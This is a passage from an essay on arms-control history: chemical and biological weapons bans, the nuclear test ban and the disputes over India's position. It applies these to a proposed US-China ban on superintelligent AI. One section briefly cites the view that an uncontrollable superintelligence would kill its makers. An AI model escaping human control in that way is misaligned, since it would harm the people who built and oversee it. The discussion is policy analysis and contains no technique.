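The reserve lasted until 13 May 1991, when Bush's *Statement on Chemical Weapons* (1991) committed the United States "unconditionally" to destroying all its stocks within ten years of the treaty taking effect. He also gave up any use of chemical weapons, even in retaliation. The Christian Science Monitor reported that the administration admitted its earlier position had been extremely unpopular in Geneva, where only the Soviet Union had endorsed it. The Gulf War had just persuaded many observers that the United States could deter a gas attack with conventional weapons. A Los Angeles Times editorial, *Wiping the Slate Clean*, complained that Washington had acted as "headmaster of the proceedings" and had helped to delay agreement for some 20 months.

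In the same statement, Bush addressed the problem of states that stayed outside by proposing that parties refuse to trade with them in weapons-related materials. This puts pressure on outsiders without giving any party a privilege, and a state can escape the pressure by accepting the same rule as everyone else.

The two percent episode partly supports the reply to the ladder-pulling charge. A superpower asked for an exemption, other states called it discriminatory, and the final text left it out. But the states without weapons had little leverage, and there was no agreement until the United States decided it no longer needed the reserve.

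### What happened to the weapons

Eight states declared stockpiles: the United States, Russia, India, Albania, Libya, Iraq, Syria and one that asked the OPCW not to name it, generally understood to be South Korea. The declared stocks totalled 72,304 tonnes, according to WFUNA. Inspectors have since confirmed that all of it was destroyed.

Destroying the stockpiles took far longer than the annex allowed. Molander had warned in 1990 that environmental and technical problems, or local opposition, might delay the work. The US Army was then planning to finish by 1999, and The Christian Science Monitor found opposition to its incinerators especially heated around a depot in Kentucky. Russia had inherited the Soviet stock and lacked the money and plants to destroy it. The Harvard Sussex Program's *The CBW Conventions Bulletin* (2000) warned that this could eventually undermine the convention's credibility.

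Russia and the United States both missed the deadline of April 2007. The annex allowed an extension to April 2012 at the latest, 15 years after the convention took effect, and they missed that deadline too. The other parties did not punish them and let them continue under closer reporting. By October 2015, states with chemical weapons had destroyed about 90 percent of the world's stockpile, according to VOA. Russia finished in September 2017, and the United States destroyed its last munitions at the Kentucky depot in July 2023. The American programme had cost tens of billions of dollars.

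The two strongest owners, the United States and Russia, kept chemical weapons for years after the treaty's deadline for destroying them. During those years the treaty was less equal in practice than on paper, and it is hard to say whether the other parties would have been as patient with a small, unpopular state. However, the treaty set percentages and dates for destruction, which made the delay visible. The NPT's disarmament promise has no date, so nobody can prove that the nuclear powers are late.

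Syria is the convention's worst failure. It joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people, and declared a stockpile that other countries helped to remove and destroy. International investigators later concluded that Syrian government forces had gone on using sarin and chlorine. Article XII lets the parties suspend a violator's rights, but they first used this power in 2021, when they took away Syria's vote after the attacks had already happened. Destroying a declared stockpile also does not prove that a state has no undeclared one. Britain has accused Russia of using a nerve agent in Salisbury in 2018, a few months after Russia announced that its stock was gone.

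Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not joined the Convention, and Israel has signed but not ratified it. According to Kamal's article, some countries in the Middle East were reluctant partly because they felt that others were asking them to give up chemical weapons without putting equal pressure on their neighbour to give up its nuclear option. A ban can treat its members equally and still favour a state that has a stronger weapon covered by a different treaty, or by none.

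### Seats on the Council

Article VIII gives every party one vote in the Conference, the body in which they all meet. The 41-member Executive Council does much of the work between meetings, and there the votes are equal but access to the seats is not. The convention divides 40 seats among five regions and rotates the last one between Asia and Latin America. Within each region, a certain number should, as a rule, go to the states with the most significant chemical industries:

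| Region | Seats | Seats for large chemical industries |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 9 | 3 |
| Asia | 9 | 4 |
| Eastern Europe | 5 | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 7 | 3 |
| Western Europe and other states | 10 | 5 |
| Asia or Latin America, in turn | 1 | 0 |

Kamal had feared that the five permanent members of the Security Council would get permanent seats, or that countries with large chemical industries would get extra weight. The five did not get permanent seats, but countries with large industries did get moderate extra weight, since 16 of the 41 seats favour them. Decisions of substance need two-thirds of all members, or 28 votes, so any 14 members can block one, and those 16 could do so by voting together.

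The Chemical Weapons Convention reserves some Executive Council seats for the states with the largest chemical industries in each region, so states don't have a strictly equal say. The holders of these seats rarely have a reason to act as a bloc, since three are African and only five come from the Western group. The states with the largest industries also admit the most inspectors, which gives them a fair claim to help supervise the inspectorate. Their position isn't permanent, because a country that builds a chemical industry can gain a seat, whereas no other country can become a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT. Power outside the Council doesn't guarantee a seat either. Russia lost its seat in November 2023 because too few parties voted for it.

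The convention's amendment rules treat states more equally than the NPT's do. A change to the main articles needs the support of a majority of all parties, and any party can block it by voting against it.

### Small amounts of the worst chemicals

The convention allows each party to make Schedule 1 chemicals for research, medicine, drugs or protection, for instance to test gas masks and antidotes, and to have one small plant for the purpose. A state may hold no more than one tonne of these chemicals in total at any time. The plant must be open to inspectors.

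The allowance is formally equal, because the former owner of 40,000 tonnes gets the same one tonne as a state that never had any. In practice only countries with good laboratories can use it. The former possessors also have chemists and records from their old programmes, and no treaty can destroy that knowledge. If the convention collapsed, they could probably rebuild faster than most other states.

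Article X allows every party to research protection against chemical weapons, take part in exchanges of protective equipment, and ask for help if someone attacks or threatens it. Kamal had wanted compulsory provisions on assistance, and complained that nearly all developed countries avoided the expense. Under the final text, each party must do at least one of three things: pay into a fund, agree in advance to supply help, or declare what help it could offer. Each party decides how much to contribute.

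### The Australia Group

The longest dispute has been over trade. The Australia Group is an informal association of governments that coordinate export licences for chemicals and equipment useful in making weapons. It began in 1985, after Iraq used gas against Iran. According to the news chronology printed with Kamal's article, its 19 members met in Paris in December 1988, added a ninth chemical to the list they all controlled, and expanded a separate warning list from 32 chemicals to 35. Several of the nine have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in some inks and dyes but can be turned into mustard gas in one reaction.

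Developing countries objected that a group of mostly rich exporters was deciding which of them could buy industrial chemicals. Kamal opposed export controls as a discriminatory half-measure and warned that the ban might be used to deny developing countries normal chemical technology. He and others wanted protection in the treaty and got Article XI, which gives parties the right to take part in the fullest possible exchange of chemicals, equipment and knowledge for permitted purposes. It also forbids them to maintain trade restrictions among themselves that are "incompatible with the obligations undertaken under this Convention".

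Iran, Cuba and other critics of the Australia Group, whose members coordinate export controls on chemicals, have argued that once a state has joined the convention, declared its plants and admitted inspectors, other members should not apply a second set of controls to it. They want the group to disband. Its members answer that Article I also forbids them to help anyone, "in any way", to make chemical weapons, so licences that prevent such help are compatible with the convention and may even be necessary to comply with it. They add that licensing checks sales without stopping legitimate trade. In 1992 they promised to review their controls for the benefit of states that fully complied with the new treaty, but they have kept the group going.

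The exporters had evidence that trade in civilian goods could arm a state. In December 1988 the West German government reported on five firms accused of illegally supplying Iraq with chemicals and equipment for weapons. The following month a newspaper reported that another German firm had played a central role in designing a factory at Rabta in Libya. American officials said the factory would make mustard gas and sarin, and Libya said it would make medicines. The American government doubted that a single visit could establish which was true, because such a plant could be altered on short notice to look like an ordinary one. If that is right, inspection alone can miss a weapons programme, so controls on ingredients are worth having.

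That justifies some form of control, but it doesn't justify leaving the decisions to a club. Members often exempt one another from licences, so a factory in a non-member state can face delays that its competitors escape. This makes trade unequal in effect even among states with the same duties under the convention. Non-members also have no vote on the list, as with the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The convention offers a fairer model, because all the parties accepted its rules limiting trade in scheduled chemicals with states that have not joined. The OPCW could in principle keep a common export list too, but the states that own the technology would then have to accept being outvoted. India, a long-standing critic of such clubs, gained a say over the list when it joined the Australia Group in 2018, but the position of the countries still outside did not change.

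## Why the powers agreed to give up chemical and biological weapons

The governments that finished negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992 could learn from the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The earlier treaty also set one rule for every party, but it gave nobody the job of checking compliance, and the Soviet Union violated it on an enormous scale. Its history helps to explain why strong states accept equal bans on some weapons but not others, which bears on whether the United States and China would accept one on AI.

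### A ban without inspectors

Each party to the biological convention promises never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins (poisons that living things make) "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. As in the chemical convention, what counts as a weapon depends on the owner's purpose. A vaccine maker may grow anthrax bacteria and an army may keep a small amount to test its masks, but nobody may build a bomb to spread them.

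Article II of the Biological Weapons Convention required states to destroy their stocks or turn them over to peaceful use within nine months of the convention taking effect on 26 March 1975. Owners of chemical weapons later got ten years and needed more. Germs are quicker to destroy because a stock weighs little and heat or disinfectant kills it, but they are also quick to replace. A laboratory that keeps one vial can grow a new stock in weeks, so a state that destroys everything else on schedule may have given up very little.

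The Biological Weapons Convention requires no declarations and has no inspectorate. Since 1987 the parties have exchanged voluntary yearly reports on their laboratories and on outbreaks of disease, but for many years fewer than half sent any. A party that suspects another of cheating may complain to the UN Security Council, which can start an investigation unless one of its five permanent members vetoes it. All parties have the same duties, but the five permanent members can block Council investigations of themselves and their allies.

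Russia has made the only formal complaint to the Council so far, accusing the United States and Ukraine in 2022 of military work in Ukrainian biological laboratories. Only China voted with it. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. The proposal fell far short of the nine votes it needed, and the American veto alone would have blocked it even with nine.

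### The American renunciation and the Soviet programme

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, whatever other countries did, and limit its research to defence. He added toxins in February 1970, and the army then destroyed its stocks. He kept the chemical weapons and promised only not to be the first to use lethal or incapacitating ones.

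Nixon said publicly that germ weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences". The private reasons were more practical. Germs take days to make people ill and depend on the weather, so commanders had little use for them. According to his speechwriter William Safire, Nixon said that if anyone attacked the United States with germs, it would reply with nuclear weapons. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, argued that germs could become a cheap means of mass killing for countries that could not afford nuclear weapons, and that American research was showing them how.

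If Meselson was right, an equal ban served the strongest state very well. That state gave up a weapon it didn't need and discouraged poorer states from acquiring a substitute for the one it kept. It is hard to call the ban equal in effect, even though it applied the same rule to every state.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and was one of its three custodians, with the United States and Britain. Within about a year its leaders set up Biopreparat, nominally a civilian pharmaceutical organisation, to develop and produce germ weapons. The Soviet programme as a whole eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, who moved to the United States in 1992, later said that Soviet officials never believed Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons.

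In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat. American officials suspected the truth and asked for an explanation, but they had no right to inspect. The Soviet Union could also have vetoed any complaint to the Security Council. Even Meselson found the meat story plausible for years. Western governments got firm evidence of the wider programme only when Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak, and a team that included Meselson then showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

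For most of two decades, then, the ban disarmed the states that complied, while the Soviet Union, which did not, had the largest biological arsenal in the world. Any equal ban that nobody can verify has this defect, which particularly favours secretive governments, as Nye warned about nuclear disarmament. The United States could tolerate this because Soviet biological weapons did not change the balance of power while both sides had thousands of nuclear warheads. A state that honoured an AI ban while its rival cheated might lose much more.

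### The protocol that failed

In 1995 the parties began negotiating a protocol, a supplementary treaty meant to repair the convention. By the spring of 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had a full draft. It would have required states to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, admit visitors to a random selection of them, and accept investigations when another party made a serious accusation.

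The United States rejected the draft protocol in July 2001, and that December it proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate. Its officials argued that visits would not catch a determined cheat, because a weapons laboratory can look just like a vaccine laboratory, and that inspectors might learn the secrets of American biodefence and drug companies. The first argument is serious. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, recalls that early planners even considered restrictions on breweries, because brewing equipment can also grow germs. But a protocol didn't have to catch every cheat to be worth having, because regular visits would have made a programme with tens of thousands of employees much harder to hide.

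In 2022 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group to reconsider verification, among other matters, and asked it to finish by the end of 2025 if possible. President Donald Trump told the UN in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the ban with an AI verification system, but didn't explain how it would work. In late 2026 the convention still had no inspectorate, and its next review conference was due by the end of 2027. Lewis, writing in August 2026, saw little interest in formal agreements of any kind.

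### Were the weapons dispensable?

One explanation for the chemical and biological bans is that the great powers accepted equal rules because they could do without the weapons. The weapons had doubtful value on the battlefield, most people found them repulsive, and the strongest states could still rely on nuclear arms. If this explanation is complete, the two conventions are weak evidence of whether states would accept an equal ban on something they badly want.

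The wider history of arms control fits this explanation fairly well. *AI and Arms Control*, a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, notes that the ban on permanently blinding lasers has worked very well so far, while attempts to limit submarine warfare and the bombing of cities failed. No army has depended on blinding lasers, but submarines and bombers were central to how states fought the Second World War.

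Chemical and biological weapons were dispensable to the powers but still useful. The Japanese army spread plague in Chinese cities during the Second World War, which Lewis overlooks in writing that biological weapons are easy to make and hard to use, and that nobody has used one apart from two small attacks, on a salad bar and a subway. American trials over the Pacific in the 1960s also suggested that germs sprayed from one aircraft could infect people across a very large area. Gas helped Iraq stop offensives by poorly protected Iranian troops in the 1980s. It does much less harm to an army with good masks and suits, so rich states, which fight well-equipped enemies and have other ways to kill, lost less by giving it up than a state in Iraq's position would.

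The Soviet Union built germ weapons even though it had a vast nuclear arsenal. Having a better weapon in reserve can explain why a government signs a ban, but it doesn't guarantee that the government will obey it.

This explanation doesn't cover every state that gave up its chemical weapons, because Libya and Syria had no nuclear arms to fall back on. Libya joined the chemical convention in 2004 as part of a deal to escape its isolation, and Syria joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes. Both seem to have decided that the weapons weren't worth the outside pressure that came with keeping them openly. The taboo against such weapons, which is much older than the Geneva Protocol of 1925, probably added to that pressure. The biological convention's preamble calls the use of germs "repugnant to the conscience of mankind". The taboo didn't stop Iraq from using gas, but it made gas embarrassing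 to own.

### An equal ban the owners refused

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons applies an equal ban to a weapon its owners rely on. At the UN, 122 states voted to adopt it in July 2017, and it took effect in January 2021. No party may develop, test, make, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or let another state station them on its territory. The treaty has no cut-off date and no favoured class of states. A nuclear-armed state may join if it immediately takes its weapons off operational status and destroys them under an agreed plan. In 2022 the parties set a ten-year limit for that destruction.

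On paper, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons fixes the main fault critics find in the NPT, and more than 70 states have joined it. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has, and neither has any member of NATO, the military alliance that relies on American nuclear protection. The United States, Britain and France said on the day it was adopted that they did not intend ever to join. They have since moved further from disarmament. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) reports that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and that France announced a plan in March to enlarge its arsenal.

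Supporters of the nuclear treaty reply that stigma takes time to develop. Almost seventy years passed between the ban on using gas in 1925 and the ban on owning it, and some of the states that gave it up had spent much of that time making more. This is a fair reason not to dismiss the treaty after a few years. But the great powers had at least signed the Geneva Protocol, whereas the nuclear-armed states boycotted the 2017 negotiations.

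South Africa, which has joined the nuclear ban, is the only country to have built nuclear weapons and then dismantled them all. It took apart its six bombs around 1990, when the Cold War was ending, Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola, and the white minority government was preparing to negotiate an end to its rule. So even South Africa gave up its weapons when its government no longer thought it needed them.

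### Superintelligence and the systems just below it

Supporters of a ban on superintelligence think it would be as easy to prohibit as biological weapons, or easier. Andrea Miotti, who leads the campaign group ControlAI, argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) that governments should act now rather than wait for another "warning shot". Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that a superintelligence nobody could control would kill its makers too. A germ weapon might drift back over the attacker's own troops, but on this view a superintelligence would certainly destroy its owner. A government that believed this would have no motive to cheat, so a ban might need less policing than the biological convention did.

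However, the argument depends on what governments believe, and a government that expects to control superintelligence will see it as the greatest prize. According to Business Standard's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026), Trump posted "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" in September 2026 and then rejected global control of AI in a speech at the UN. There are also signs that China's government doubts it could control such AI. Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026) reports that China's spy chief warned the same month that runaway AI could threaten Communist Party control, and that an American official said this reflected private thinking in Xi Jinping's government. A ruling party with that fear has a selfish reason to want AI it can control.

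The harder problem is where to draw the line, because nobody knows how capable a system must be before its makers lose control of it. A cautious ban would have to set its limit well below superintelligence and forbid systems that might be safe and could speed up research, run companies and help to win wars. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that arms control was built for counting and capping weapons, while AI is a general-purpose capability over which states compete through chips, factories, talent and energy. Banning germ weapons did not take away any civilian benefits, because the convention still allowed work on vaccines and medicine. In this respect advanced AI is harder to ban than nuclear weapons, which states can't use to grow their economies.

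AI may be easier to check than germs, at least during training, because large training runs need chips that inspectors can count, but critics doubt even that. The Washington Examiner's *No to an AI armistice with China* argues that the United States could not rely on catching Chinese violations, partly because China broke up much of the American spy network there more than a decade ago. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* accepts talks but warns against enforceable limits, and points out that the Washington Naval Treaty and the biological convention both began as talks. Its concern is that other countries would use an American limit to catch up. Global Times and the Indian critics fear instead that a limit would keep everyone else behind.

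### Bargaining between unequals

Another objection is that rivals agree to limit a decisive technology only when they are about equally strong. In *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, a column in Pakistan's Express Tribune, Mahmood (2026) writes that every bilateral agreement on strategic arms came either when the two sides had reached overall parity or when one of them decided to lock in an inferior position because it could not win the competition. His examples include SALT II, START and New START, which set the same ceilings on American and Soviet (later Russian) nuclear forces.

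The history mostly supports him, although equality didn't always mean equal numbers. The first American-Soviet agreement on missile launchers, in 1972, allowed the Soviet Union more of them because the United States was ahead in bombers and in missiles with several warheads. The Washington Naval Treaty fits his exception, since Japan settled for a smaller fleet to avoid a race it would probably lose. A possible counterexample is the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed when the Americans had several times as many warheads. But it banned nuclear tests only in the air, in space and under water, and both countries went on testing underground. China had not yet tested a bomb and denounced the treaty as an attempt by the nuclear powers to keep their monopoly.

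Mahmood's rule is based on a handful of treaties, nearly all between the same two countries, so it is weak evidence about what is possible. The chemical and biological conventions both bound states with very unequal stocks. Neither contradicts his rule, which concerns strategically critical technology, because chemical and biological weapons didn't decide which state was stronger. Unequal states can agree to an equal ban more easily when it doesn't cover the technology that makes them unequal.

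*China's AI runs on American chips*, from 80,000 Hours, estimates that the best Chinese AI models are only about six and a half months behind the best American ones, though the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power. China already applies the parity argument to nuclear weapons. *China Will Soon Have 1,000 Nuclear Missiles* (2026), from the partisan American newsletter Amuse on X, quotes a Chinese report of April 2026 that rejects three-way disarmament talks because China's force is "nowhere near" the size of America's or Russia's.

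Mahmood also writes that American policymakers want to extend their country's lead to as much as two years before negotiating an AI agreement with China, but he names none of them. Chris McGuire made essentially this case before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. He worked on AI policy towards China in the Biden White House and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, so he was not stating Trump's policy. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he puts the American lead at eight months and says tighter export controls on chips could widen it to eighteen or twenty-four. He argues that China would then fear American AI enough to want limits on it. He admits China "would have little leverage in these negotiations", and expects it to comply because the United States could use its better models to detect cheating and retaliate.

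An agreement reached this way could be equal in form, but it would be deliberate ladder-pulling, because the leading powers would block others from catching up before signing the treaty. It could still work, as the naval treaty did for more than a decade. Salib's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) argues that China will refuse any deal to slow AI that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual one. Global Times' *US should not view AI devt through lens of 'hegemonic preservation'* accepts the idea of reciprocal limits but warns that the United States could use the language of arms control to write existing technological gaps into international rules.

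In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports that several people in Washington told her the United States should get further ahead in AI so that it could be more comfortable slowing down, but none could say how far. Amodei's essay calls for a lead "as large as possible". Qian fears that getting ahead first will become a permanent excuse for not regulating the speed of AI development. Bush's plan to keep 2 percent of America's chemical weapons had the same weakness, because the United States would have decided for itself when it felt safe enough to give them up.

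### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The American and Chinese governments are talking, but about much less than a ban. In 2024 they agreed that humans, not AI, would always decide on the use of nuclear weapons. They also held one meeting on AI safety that year. According to McGuire, the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about export controls.

Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to begin new talks. At the White House in September, they set up a regular exchange on what the Trump administration calls "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*) and a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that these measures are not arms control, because they have no verification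 or enforcement and do not hold back either country's AI development. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported Bessent's statement afterwards that the two had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. He also said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer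 China-US relations* (2026) gave Xi's position in broader terms, that AI must always remain under human control. Neither account mentions a limit on training. Trump and Xi planned to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where their unfinished business included tariff cuts and the future of a trade truce.

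## Equal bans that India and Pakistan called unequal

A limit on AI training would probably forbid the next model but let owners keep their existing ones. Governments have twice tried something similar with nuclear weapons, first with a ban on further test explosions and then with a ban on making more bomb material. Both bans set the same rules for every state. But India refused the first in 1996 and Pakistan has held up the second for years, each complaining that the ban would lock in a rival's lead.

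### A ban on explosions

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids its parties to carry out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", however small. A state can build a crude bomb without testing the design, as the United States did with the one it dropped on Hiroshima. Smaller or more powerful designs are much harder to trust without a test, so a test ban limits both new and established nuclear states.

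The treaty's uniform wording required concessions from the nuclear powers. When negotiations opened in 1994, Britain and France wanted to keep a right to test warheads for safety in exceptional cases, China wanted to exempt "peaceful" explosions, and Russia wanted to allow blasts of up to ten tons (Mistry 1998, *India and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*). The United States wanted a right to leave after ten years. The final text contains none of these provisions.

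India should have been an easy signature. Its prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, had called for a halt to testing in 1954, and in 1993 India co-sponsored the UN resolution asking for the talks. Its position hardened after May 1995, when the parties to the NPT made that treaty permanent without setting a date for disarmament. By then the established nuclear powers had decades of test results. The counts below are the Arms Control Association's, as given by Lendon (2026) in *Good news*, and they include tests since the treaty:

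| Country | Nuclear tests | Last test |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,030 | September 1992 |
| Soviet Union/Russia | 715 | October 1990 |
| France | 210 | January 1996 |
| China | 45 | July 1996 |
| United Kingdom | 45 | November 1991 |
| North Korea | 6 | September 2017 |
| India | 3 | May 1998 |
| Pakistan | 2 | May 1998 |

When the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996, India had tested once, in 1974, and Pakistan and North Korea had never tested. The five states that the NPT allows to have nuclear weapons had carried out 2,045 tests. France and China kept testing until the text was almost ready. France exploded six devices after the NPT became permanent, and China's last test came six weeks before the UN General Assembly voted on the ban.

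### What the ban left to the leaders

Arundhati Ghose represented India at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where governments negotiate arms treaties by consensus. In January 1996 she recalled that India had proposed a negotiated test ban four decades earlier and that the nuclear powers had tested extensively since, according to the United Nations' *Disarmament Conference Hears Further Calls for Rapid Conclusion of Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty* (1996). In February she argued that the ban would "freeze the nuclear status of all countries", in the words of the United Nations' *Nuclear Disarmament Discussion Obstructed by Some Delegations* (1996). She said a permanent freeze would extend the NPT's discrimination for ever unless the nuclear powers also committed to eliminating their weapons.

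A freeze on testing might hurt a large, complicated arsenal more than a small one, so the word "freeze" alone doesn't prove her point. Her argument also depends on what the nuclear powers could still do without nuclear explosions. In an August speech, summarised in the United Nations' *Many Countries, Despite Concerns, Could Accept Draft Test-Ban Treaty* (1996), she said they could develop a new generation of weapons using computer simulation, laser experiments and subcritical tests, in which scientists compress plutonium with chemical explosives without setting off a self-sustaining chain reaction.

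Simulation depends heavily on data from past explosions, because a model of a bomb has to be checked against real ones. The United States could check its models against the results of a thousand tests, while India had only one. The ban therefore prohibited the explosive tests from which the nuclear-weapon states had learned, but allowed methods that worked best for states that had already tested. Ghose told the Conference in June that the text seemed "shaped more by the technological preferences of the nuclear-weapon States" than by disarmament, according to the United Nations' *Disagreement Remains on Key Issues in Nuclear Test-Ban Talks* (1996). She said India would not accept any restraint on its own capability while other states refused to eliminate their weapons.

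India was particularly concerned about China, which experts credited with more than 200 warheads. The Independent reported that India feared the treaty would leave it exposed to China and Pakistan and unable to test new devices.

India proposed a commitment to eliminate nuclear weapons within a reasonable period, though Ghose said she wasn't insisting on particular dates. It also proposed dropping the word "explosion", which Outlook India explained would extend the ban to laboratory tests and simulation. The broader ban would still have applied equally to every state, and it would have reduced the leaders' advantage.

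Seismometers can detect a nuclear explosion from another continent, but verifying India's proposed ban on laboratory work would have required permanent observers inside weapons laboratories, which Mistry thought most states would never allow. India itself had asked for a verifiable treaty in 1993, but by 1996 it argued that the limits of verification shouldn't decide what to prohibit. The Soviet Union had already run a secret germ weapons programme in breach of the Biological Weapons Convention, a broad ban without inspectors. India's version of the test ban would have been fairer among states that obeyed it, but it would also have made cheating easier.

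### Forty-four names

Ghose objected most strongly to Article XIV of the test-ban treaty, which sets the conditions for the treaty to take effect. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed ratification by any 65 states, but the test ban needs it from 44 listed states, including India. All 44 had nuclear reactors and took part in the Geneva talks.

The timing made the list of states required to ratify look aimed at India. On 20 June 1996 India announced that it would not subscribe to the draft, and on 26 June it withdrew its monitoring stations from the planned detection network. An earlier draft had required ratification by the states that hosted certain stations, so the withdrawal would have taken India off the list. Two days later the chairman produced a new draft that based the list on reactors instead, which put India back on it. Britain, Russia, China, Pakistan and Egypt had all insisted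 that the states able to test must join. India replied that nobody had ever tried to impose treaty obligations on a country that had already refused the treaty.

The chairman pointed out that the clause imposed no legal obligation, because a state that doesn't ratify isn't bound. But it gave each of the 44 a veto over the treaty's entry into force, including India, which said it would have let the treaty go ahead without it. Mexico's delegate had warned that a single state could hold up the ban for unrelated reasons, and that listing certain states put their interests above everybody else's. A treaty can therefore prohibit the same things for all its members and still give some of them much more say over whether it ever takes effect.

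India blocked the text in Geneva. Australia took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions. Bhutan and Libya joined India in voting against it. India declared that it would "never sign this unequal Treaty, not now, not later".

### Three replies to India

John Holum, who directed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, answered that the test ban also restricted the leading nuclear powers. He said that keeping an old design safe is "a far cry from the confident development of new ones". He listed weapons that the United States would have to curtail or abandon, including an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion. Mistry adds that most countries had already given up nuclear weapons under the NPT, so the test ban restricted them little further. It mainly affected the five nuclear powers and the few states, such as India, Pakistan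 and Israel, that had stayed outside the NPT and kept their nuclear options open.

Holum was right about new designs, and his argument refutes the cruder claim that the ban restrained only weaker states. But the ban preserved the advantage of states that had already tested advanced weapons. If a state with tested hydrogen bombs and a state that has conducted one small test both stop testing, both make a sacrifice, but the first keeps its hydrogen bombs.

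A second reply is that many states without nuclear weapons wanted the treaty. South Africa, which had dismantled its own bombs, pressed for it alongside Australia and Japan, and 127 states co-sponsored the resolution that adopted it. A country that doesn't want a bomb loses nothing when testing stops, and gains if the great powers' competition slows. India's UN ambassador, Prakash Shah, countered that almost every non-aligned country that spoke in the debate had shared India's objections. Colombia, for example, co-sponsored the resolution but complained that the treaty set no time frame for reaching a world without nuclear weapons. These states largely agreed with India about the treaty's flaws but still thought it was worth having.

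The third reply is about India's motives. The American negotiator, Stephen Ledogar, called India "insincere" and said it opposed the ban only to keep its nuclear option, according to RFE/RL (1996). Pakistan's ambassador, Munir Akram, made the same accusation at greater length. He agreed that the draft should have been broader and promised more disarmament, but he was ready to endorse it as a first step that would restrain nuclear weapons in his region. He then said that Pakistan could not sign while India kept its nuclear option, IPS reported.

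Mistry's account partly supports the critics. He attributes India's refusal to security, prestige and domestic politics. India held a general election in the spring of 1996, and a weak coalition took office when no party wanted to look soft on nuclear weapons. In March India had told the Conference that nuclear weapons weren't essential to its security, but by June it was citing national security as a reason to reject the treaty.

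What India did next is more revealing. In May 1998 it tested again, and Pakistan followed. India immediately said it would consider accepting some of the treaty's undertakings, and that September its prime minister told the UN that India was ready to bring talks on joining to a successful conclusion. The nuclear powers still had no timetable for disarmament, so the missing timetable can't have been India's whole reason for refusing. But the change of heart supports the other half of Ghose's case. Once India had collected fresh test data, a ban on further testing cost it less. (It still hasn't signed, though it has not tested since.)

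India was not against equal bans in general. At a press conference the day after the General Assembly vote, Shah mentioned that India had ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention the week before (United Nations, *Press Conference Sponsored by India*, 1996). That convention required states to destroy their existing weapons, including India's own stockpile, whereas the ban India rejected a few days later left existing weapons in place.

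### The test ban in 2026

Thirty years on, the treaty is still not in force because it lacks ratifications from nine of the 44 listed states. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel signed but haven't ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed. Russia ratified but withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying it should be in the same position as the United States. Even so, only India, Pakistan and North Korea have openly tested since 1996, and in January 2026 the world passed its previous longest period without a known nuclear test, a little over eight years and four months.

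The norm is now weaker than that record suggests. In October 2025 President Trump said the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with Russia and China, and a week later Vladimir Putin ordered Russian preparations. In February 2026 Christopher Yeaw, an American assistant secretary of state, said the country would not remain at an "intolerable disadvantage", according to Tandon's *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests* (2026). He called the treaty "a fig leaf" and accused China of a small secret explosion in June 2020, which China denies. The treaty's monitoring organisation had detected nothing that looked like a weapon test, but its head conceded that the network can detect only explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. A month after Yeaw's remarks, another State Department official told the Senate that the government had not decided what a testing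 programme would look like, according to Newsmax's *State Dept* (2026).

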